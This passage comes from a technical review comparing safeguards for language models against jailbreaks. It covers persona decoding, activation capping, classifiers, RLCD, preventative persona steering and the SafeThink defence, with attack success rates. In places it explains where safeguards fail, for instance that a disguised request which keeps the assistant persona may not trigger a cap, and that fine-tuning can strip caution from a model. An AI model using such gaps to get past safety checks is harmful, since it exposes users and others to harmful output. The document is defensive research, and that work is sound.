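Public classifiers vary in quality. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful ones when the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless. Another classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every comparison.

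Anthropic's classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reversed prompt can describe an assistant that does any kind of harm, so persona decoding might improve replies about fraud or harassment too. Broader classifiers are possible, but they would have to handle many more borderline cases, which could increase wrongful refusals.

A good classifier also leaves fewer failures for steering to correct. In the earlier example, the assistant gave 10 harmful answers per million requests. If a classifier stopped 95% of them, an average of 0.5 per million would remain. Steering that halved the remaining rate would prevent one harmful answer for every four million extra generations.

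### Keeping the model near its assistant persona

Activation capping has a similar aim to persona decoding but doesn't need a second branch. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how researchers averaged a model's activations when it answered as its normal assistant and when it played other characters. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, that points from role-play towards the assistant. During a reply, the method changes the activation h in selected layers to

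h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the measurement is 7, nothing changes. If the measurement is 3, the method adds 2v, which raises it to 5 when v has length 1. A reply that stays in the normal range is therefore left alone, whereas persona decoding subtracts the reversed prompt at every step.

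The researchers tested capping on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B with jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models in the study. A 60% reduction from those rates would still leave about 26% to 36% of attacks successful.

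The cap may work less well in use than that result suggests. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test that they then reported, and they tested only attacks that change the model's persona. A disguised request that leaves the model in its normal assistant role might not trigger the cap at all. The researchers also list production use as an open problem.

Capping takes a few thousand multiplications per token in each selected layer, which is negligible compared with a second pass through a 32-billion-parameter model. But it requires access to activations, so API customers can't use it either.

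The threshold may also need a separate setting for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's normal assistant state in 31 languages. It was above the English threshold in English but below it in the other 30 languages. A cap set in English would alter ordinary replies in all 30, most strongly in the languages with the least text on the web.

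The direction transferred better than the threshold. When Yoo and colleagues steered towards the assistant at every step instead of capping, the share of clearly harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak in nine languages fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. At the higher steering strengths, the English direction worked about as well as one computed in the user's own language.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the main results. The figures for ROSE, the handwritten-prompt version of persona decoding, come from the earlier jailbreak test on newer chat models.

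| Safeguard | Model | Attack success, before → after | Share removed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% → 20.1% | 67% | About twice the arithmetic |
| SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.3% → 0.7% | 94% | 3% more time per token |
| FineSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6% → 1.9% | 96% | Probably small |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → under 5% | At least 94% | 23.7% more computation |
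| Activation capping | Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Not directly comparable | Nearly 60% | Negligible arithmetic |

These results don't give a reliable ranking of the safeguards. The ROSE and *FineSteer* tests used the same model, but the attack success rate before steering differed by 11 points between them, so the attacks or the judging must have differed. The classifier test covered only chemical weapons, and the capping test only persona jailbreaks. ROSE's result may also include the effect of its safe prompt.

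A fair experiment would test each safeguard on the same preference-trained model with the same safe prompt. It would also hold the rate of wrongful refusals equal, because any safeguard can stop more attacks by refusing more often. Attackers would need to know which safeguard they faced and have time to adapt to it. Each safeguard would also need to use the same amount of computing. For an 8-billion-parameter assistant, that would mean testing persona decoding against a classifier of the same size.

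## Can steering be combined with training, or trained in?

Developers can train the contrast between a good and a bad persona into a model's weights, so that it doesn't need a second pass for every token. They can also steer a model during training to keep it from learning a bad trait, or after training to restore caution that further training has weakened. Each approach has reduced harmful or unwanted behaviour in experiments. But the models either had no preference training or had lost some of its effect, so the results are weak evidence of how steering would affect an assistant whose preference training is intact.

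### Using the contrast to make training data

In constitution-based training, a model compares two answers to the same request. The answers are often about equally good, and the model's choice is then mostly noise. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. Both answers helped the user, yet the judging model gave one a 58% chance of being better.

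Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), makes the two answers differ by design:

1. Write two versions of each request, one with a short note asking for a harmless reply and one with a note asking for a harmful reply.
2. Have the model answer both.
3. Label the answer to the harmless version as preferred, without checking either answer.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

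The team kept the wording of the two notes as similar as possible so that the answers would differ almost only in harmfulness. ROSE's safe and reversed prompts differ in many ways besides harmfulness, so ROSE may also amplify differences unrelated to harm.

In RLCD the negative persona writes complete harmful answers, which it never does in persona decoding. The reward model learns to score whole replies, so training can also correct their opening words. Training on complete replies could make "Sure" less likely in the earlier example, where token-by-token steering couldn't because both personas began with "Sure" half the time.

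Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on just over 40,000 conversations. In one version LLaMA-7B also wrote the pairs of answers, and in the other a 30-billion-parameter model did. GPT-4 then compared the RLCD model's replies with those of three alternatives, and the table shows how often it judged the RLCD model's reply more harmless.

| Alternative | Pairs written by the 7B model | Pairs written by the 30B model |
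|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B without training | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| Constitution-based training | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Context distillation | 69.7% | 64.5% |

Human raters compared 200 replies and agreed that RLCD beat constitution-based training. But with the 7B data, they saw almost no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation, a simpler method described below. Like the win rates in ROSE's jailbreak test, these preferences don't measure how often a model fails.

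RLCD's advantage also depended on a weak judge. When the team had the model judge the RLCD pairs instead of labelling them automatically, GPT-4 preferred the automatically labelled version 86% of the time with the 7B model but only 54.6% with the 30B model. Even the better of the two RLCD reward models agreed with human harmlessness labels 55.9% of the time. Today's models are much better judges than LLaMA-30B, so automatic labels probably have less of an advantage now.

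A successor, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), argues that the positive prompt doesn't always produce the better answer. It still uses the two prompts to generate answers, but also scores the answers with a contrasting pair of prompts, then trains with direct preference optimisation.

More recent work uses contrastive decoding to generate training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model with its version from before instruction tuning. The resulting text emphasises what the tuning added, and models of any size or design can learn from it. The aim is better instruction following, though, and no recent study seems to do the same with a safe and a reversed persona.

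### Removing the second pass

Context distillation uses only the positive prompt. A developer collects the model's answers under that prompt, deletes the prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the requests and answers. The model learns to answer without the prompt the way it did with it.

A developer could distil persona decoding in the same way, by collecting steered replies and fine-tuning the model on them. The trained model would need at most one system prompt and only one forward pass per token, because its own logits would approximate the steered ones.

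Training the steering in replaces extra computation on every reply with a single large amount up front. Writing RLCD's pairs took about 80,000 generations, as many as persona decoding adds over 80,000 requests. Training adds considerably more computation, but a busy service could still make up the total quickly. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the trained-in caution, though they could fine-tune it away, whereas they could simply leave out a decoding method.

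A disadvantage of training the contrast into a model is that its strength is then fixed. If a host finds too many wrongful refusals, it can lower γ in seconds when the contrast is applied during decoding, but it would have to retrain a distilled model. It also could not apply a trained-in contrast only to suspicious requests.

Steering such a model again would probably add little. Persona decoding weights each token by p⁺ · (p⁺/p⁻)^γ, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities under the two prompts. Suppose a developer first trains the safe-prompted model using log(p⁺/p⁻) as the reward. In the ideal case, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

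p⁺ · (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β),

where β is the setting that limits drift from the starting model. Steering with the same ratio then raises the exponent to 1/β + γ. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the result is the same as steering the original model at γ = 2, a strength that reduced formatting accuracy in most of the models Dong and colleagues tested.

So training and steering with the same contrast push the model further in one direction, and the side effects can grow even when little safety gain remains. The calculation is only a guide, because training would change both personas' probabilities and steering would then use the changed probabilities. RLCD's published comparisons don't include a steered version of the trained model.

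### Adding the bad trait during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, introduced a way to steer a model during training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. It is a difference between average activations, like the assistant direction in activation capping.

Subtracting the vector while a model is in use suppresses the trait. Preventative steering does the opposite during fine-tuning. At one or more layers, it replaces the activation h with

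h + εv,

where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. The developer removes the vector once training ends. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains the idea as a constant dose of the trait. Because the vector already supplies it, fine-tuning has less reason to move the weights in that direction to match bad training data.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on viciously harmful advice and had GPT-4.1-mini score its later replies for malice from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 without protection, 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. With milder training data, ε = 2 lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

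The effect depended on which vector was used. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. In ROSE's tests on CValues, by contrast, an irrelevant prompt produced most of the gain.

Preventative steering can also block behavior the developer wants the model to learn. In one experiment, the malicious training replies were written entirely in capital letters. An unprotected model later wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for a model protected at ε = 2. Settings strong enough to remove nearly all the malice also mostly blocked the capitals.

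Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with text. During training, the developer starts each request with an instruction that brings out the bad trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. This makes it the training-time method most similar to a reversed system prompt. Rotating three such instructions lowered the malice score to 31.6, about the same as the vector at ε = 2.

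The two methods differed much more when the model was already malicious. When Grant and colleagues trained such a model on more malicious data, the vector lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the three prompts lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, but still far worse than the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, prompts were better at keeping a normal model from becoming malicious, with a final score of 0.9 compared with 55.8 for the vector. A developer would therefore have to test both methods on their own model.

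The explanation for preventative steering is also incomplete. At ε = 2 the vector made the training data harder to predict, when it should have made it easier if it simply accounted for the malice in the data. Grant and colleagues found that the vector reversed part of the training signal, so that each update pushed the model away from malice. Forcing the same reversal without a vector kept the malice score at 0.5 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally. But when they removed the reversed part of the signal from preventative steering, the defence weakened but did not disappear, so something else must contribute.

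### Effects on ability and refusals

Preventative steering seems to preserve general ability better than steering a finished model. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. The table shows the results of using each method to bring hallucination back to its original level.

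| Condition | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% | Not given as a number |
| Fine-tuned, steered while in use | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% | Largely preserved |

Steering the finished model reduced new knowledge by 56 points, four times as much as preventative steering did. In a separate experiment on harmless medical data, preventative steering barely affected MMLU scores.

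These experiments didn't test refusals, but Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three chat models on replies that showed either hallucination or sycophancy, and raised the strength of preventative steering in steps. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table compares attack success rates without steering and at the highest strength.

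| Model | After training on hallucinated replies | After training on sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

With the hallucination data, preventative steering cut successful attacks by 64% on Llama and by more than 90% on both Qwen models. Most of this reduction came at steering strengths where the models still hallucinated in over 96% of cases. The hallucination vector therefore seems to affect refusals more than it affects hallucination, but Tang and colleagues don't establish why.

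With the sycophancy data, the effects were small and the tests gave conflicting results. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench result didn't change, but the model complied with 59% of XSTest's unsafe requests, up from 42%. MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are especially uncertain.

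The large gains mostly reflect damage that steering prevented. Tang and colleagues reported attack success only for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether any of them ended up safer than the original. They also applied run-time steering only to the original models, so the study doesn't show whether the effects of the two kinds of steering would add up.

### Recovering safety in reasoning models

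Developers often train a chat model further so that it reasons at length before answering. This training rewards correct answers and can weaken refusals. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Hades, a set of attacks that hide harmful requests in images. The attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

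The SafeThink defence uses a guard model, Llama-Guard-3, to score each step of the reasoning. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and generates the step again. It doesn't subtract logits or use a negative persona.

Ghosal and colleagues tested SafeThink on six reasoning models that accept images, using four sets of jailbreaks. The table gives some of the largest reductions.

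| Model | Attack set | Attack success, without → with SafeThink | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Hades | 69.07% → 5.65% | 92% |
| OpenVLThinker | Hades | 66.7% → 2.2% | 97% |
| LlamaV-o1 | JailbreakV-28K | 63.33% → 5.74% | 91% |
| OpenVLThinker | FigStep | 49.2% → 4.4% | 91% |
| Vision-R1 | MM-SafetyBench | 59.64% → 2.84% | 95% |
| LLaVA-CoT | MM-SafetyBench | 58.14% → 7.91% | 86% |

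Averaged across models, SafeThink reduced attack success from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of maths problems with images, stayed at about 63.5%. With a defence that cut the reasoning short, MathVista accuracy fell to 53.0% and 31.8% of attacks still succeeded. SafeThink increased average reply time by only about 4%.

Steering was usually needed for at most the first three reasoning steps, much as *SafeDecoding* needed to change only the first two tokens of a reply. The wording mattered, since "Wait, think again" failed to bring the reasoning above the safety threshold. Timing mattered too: starting every reply with "Let's think about safety first", with no guard model, reduced average attack success only to 31.8%.

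Further training seems to have made the models' caution harder to elicit without erasing it. When the team sampled as many as 20 versions of the next reasoning step and kept the safest, the result still fell below the threshold. When they inserted the phrase, they needed only two versions to reach it.

The attack success rates aren't comparable with those for ROSE, because Ghosal and colleagues drew three replies to each attack and counted a success if any was harmful, even if the harm appeared only in the reasoning. They also chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four attack sets, so it might work less well on unfamiliar attacks. MathVista can't be used to measure over-refusal, because maths problems rarely sound dangerous. A stricter safety threshold lowered R1-Onevision's reasoning accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%.

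*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports similar recovery with a different method, steering along several learned safety directions. This reduced unsafe content in both the reasoning and the final replies of three models, including on kinds of prompt that the directions had not been fitted to. One of the models, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. It had no earlier preference training to recover, so the steering must have drawn on something else, perhaps what the model had learned about harm from ordinary text.

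The closest evidence for persona decoding is the ROSE experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after role-play training, where ROSE restored nearly all of the lost refusals.

### The test that would settle it

To find out whether steering adds to preference training, researchers need to test one model in four conditions, with training on or off and steering on or off. The table uses invented failure rates.

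| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference training | 40% | 20% |
| With preference training | 4% | ? |

If the missing failure rate, for a model with both training and steering, is 2%, steering halves the failures whether or not the model has been trained. If it's 4%, steering adds nothing to training. If it's 6%, steering makes the trained model worse, which might happen if the negative persona refuses more firmly than the safe one.

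Training removes 36 points of failure and steering removes 20, but there are only 40 points to remove, so the absolute gains can't simply add up. Absolute gains will always appear to overlap when both methods work well. To see whether training makes steering less effective, researchers should also compare the share of failures that steering removes in each row.

No published study seems to have tested all four conditions with persona decoding, preference training and written answers to harmful requests. The reasoning-model experiment comes close, but it uses a different kind of steering. Ghosal and colleagues give Hades results for every condition except Qwen2.5-VL with SafeThink. R1-Onevision with SafeThink was safer than its parent model, Qwen2.5-VL, without steering, so SafeThink did more than restore the safety lost in training, but it might have helped Qwen2.5-VL just as much.

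ROSE compares the base Llama 2 model and Llama-2-chat, each with and without steering, but only on a multiple-choice test. Steering removed about the same share of errors in both models, as we would expect if training did not change steering's relative effect.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, compared fine-tuning, activation steering, both and neither on three chat models. The fine-tuning used example answers instead of preference training. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9% on average, steering alone by 22%, and the two together by 27%. The combined gain is less than the sum of 31%, if all three figures are relative to the original model. Cui and Chen could not detect any effect of fine-tuning the model before steering it, so most of training's benefit seems to have overlapped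 with steering's in this case. Steering for TruthfulQA also substantially lowered MMLU scores, and the test did not measure harmful replies.

Researchers could run the missing test without training a new model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo models from before and after preference training, so a team could apply the same safe prompt, reversed prompt and contrast strength to both. The team would also need to measure over-refusal in both versions, with and without steering, since steering that helps a model before preference training could make it refuse too much afterwards.

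The test would require many prompts. Suppose steering halves the untrained model's failure rate, from 40% to 20%, but cuts the trained model's by only a quarter, from 4% to 3%. If each condition used separate prompts, a study would need about 2,950 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two proportional reductions. Using the same prompts in all four conditions would usually lower that number, as would using jailbreaks that make the trained model fail more often.
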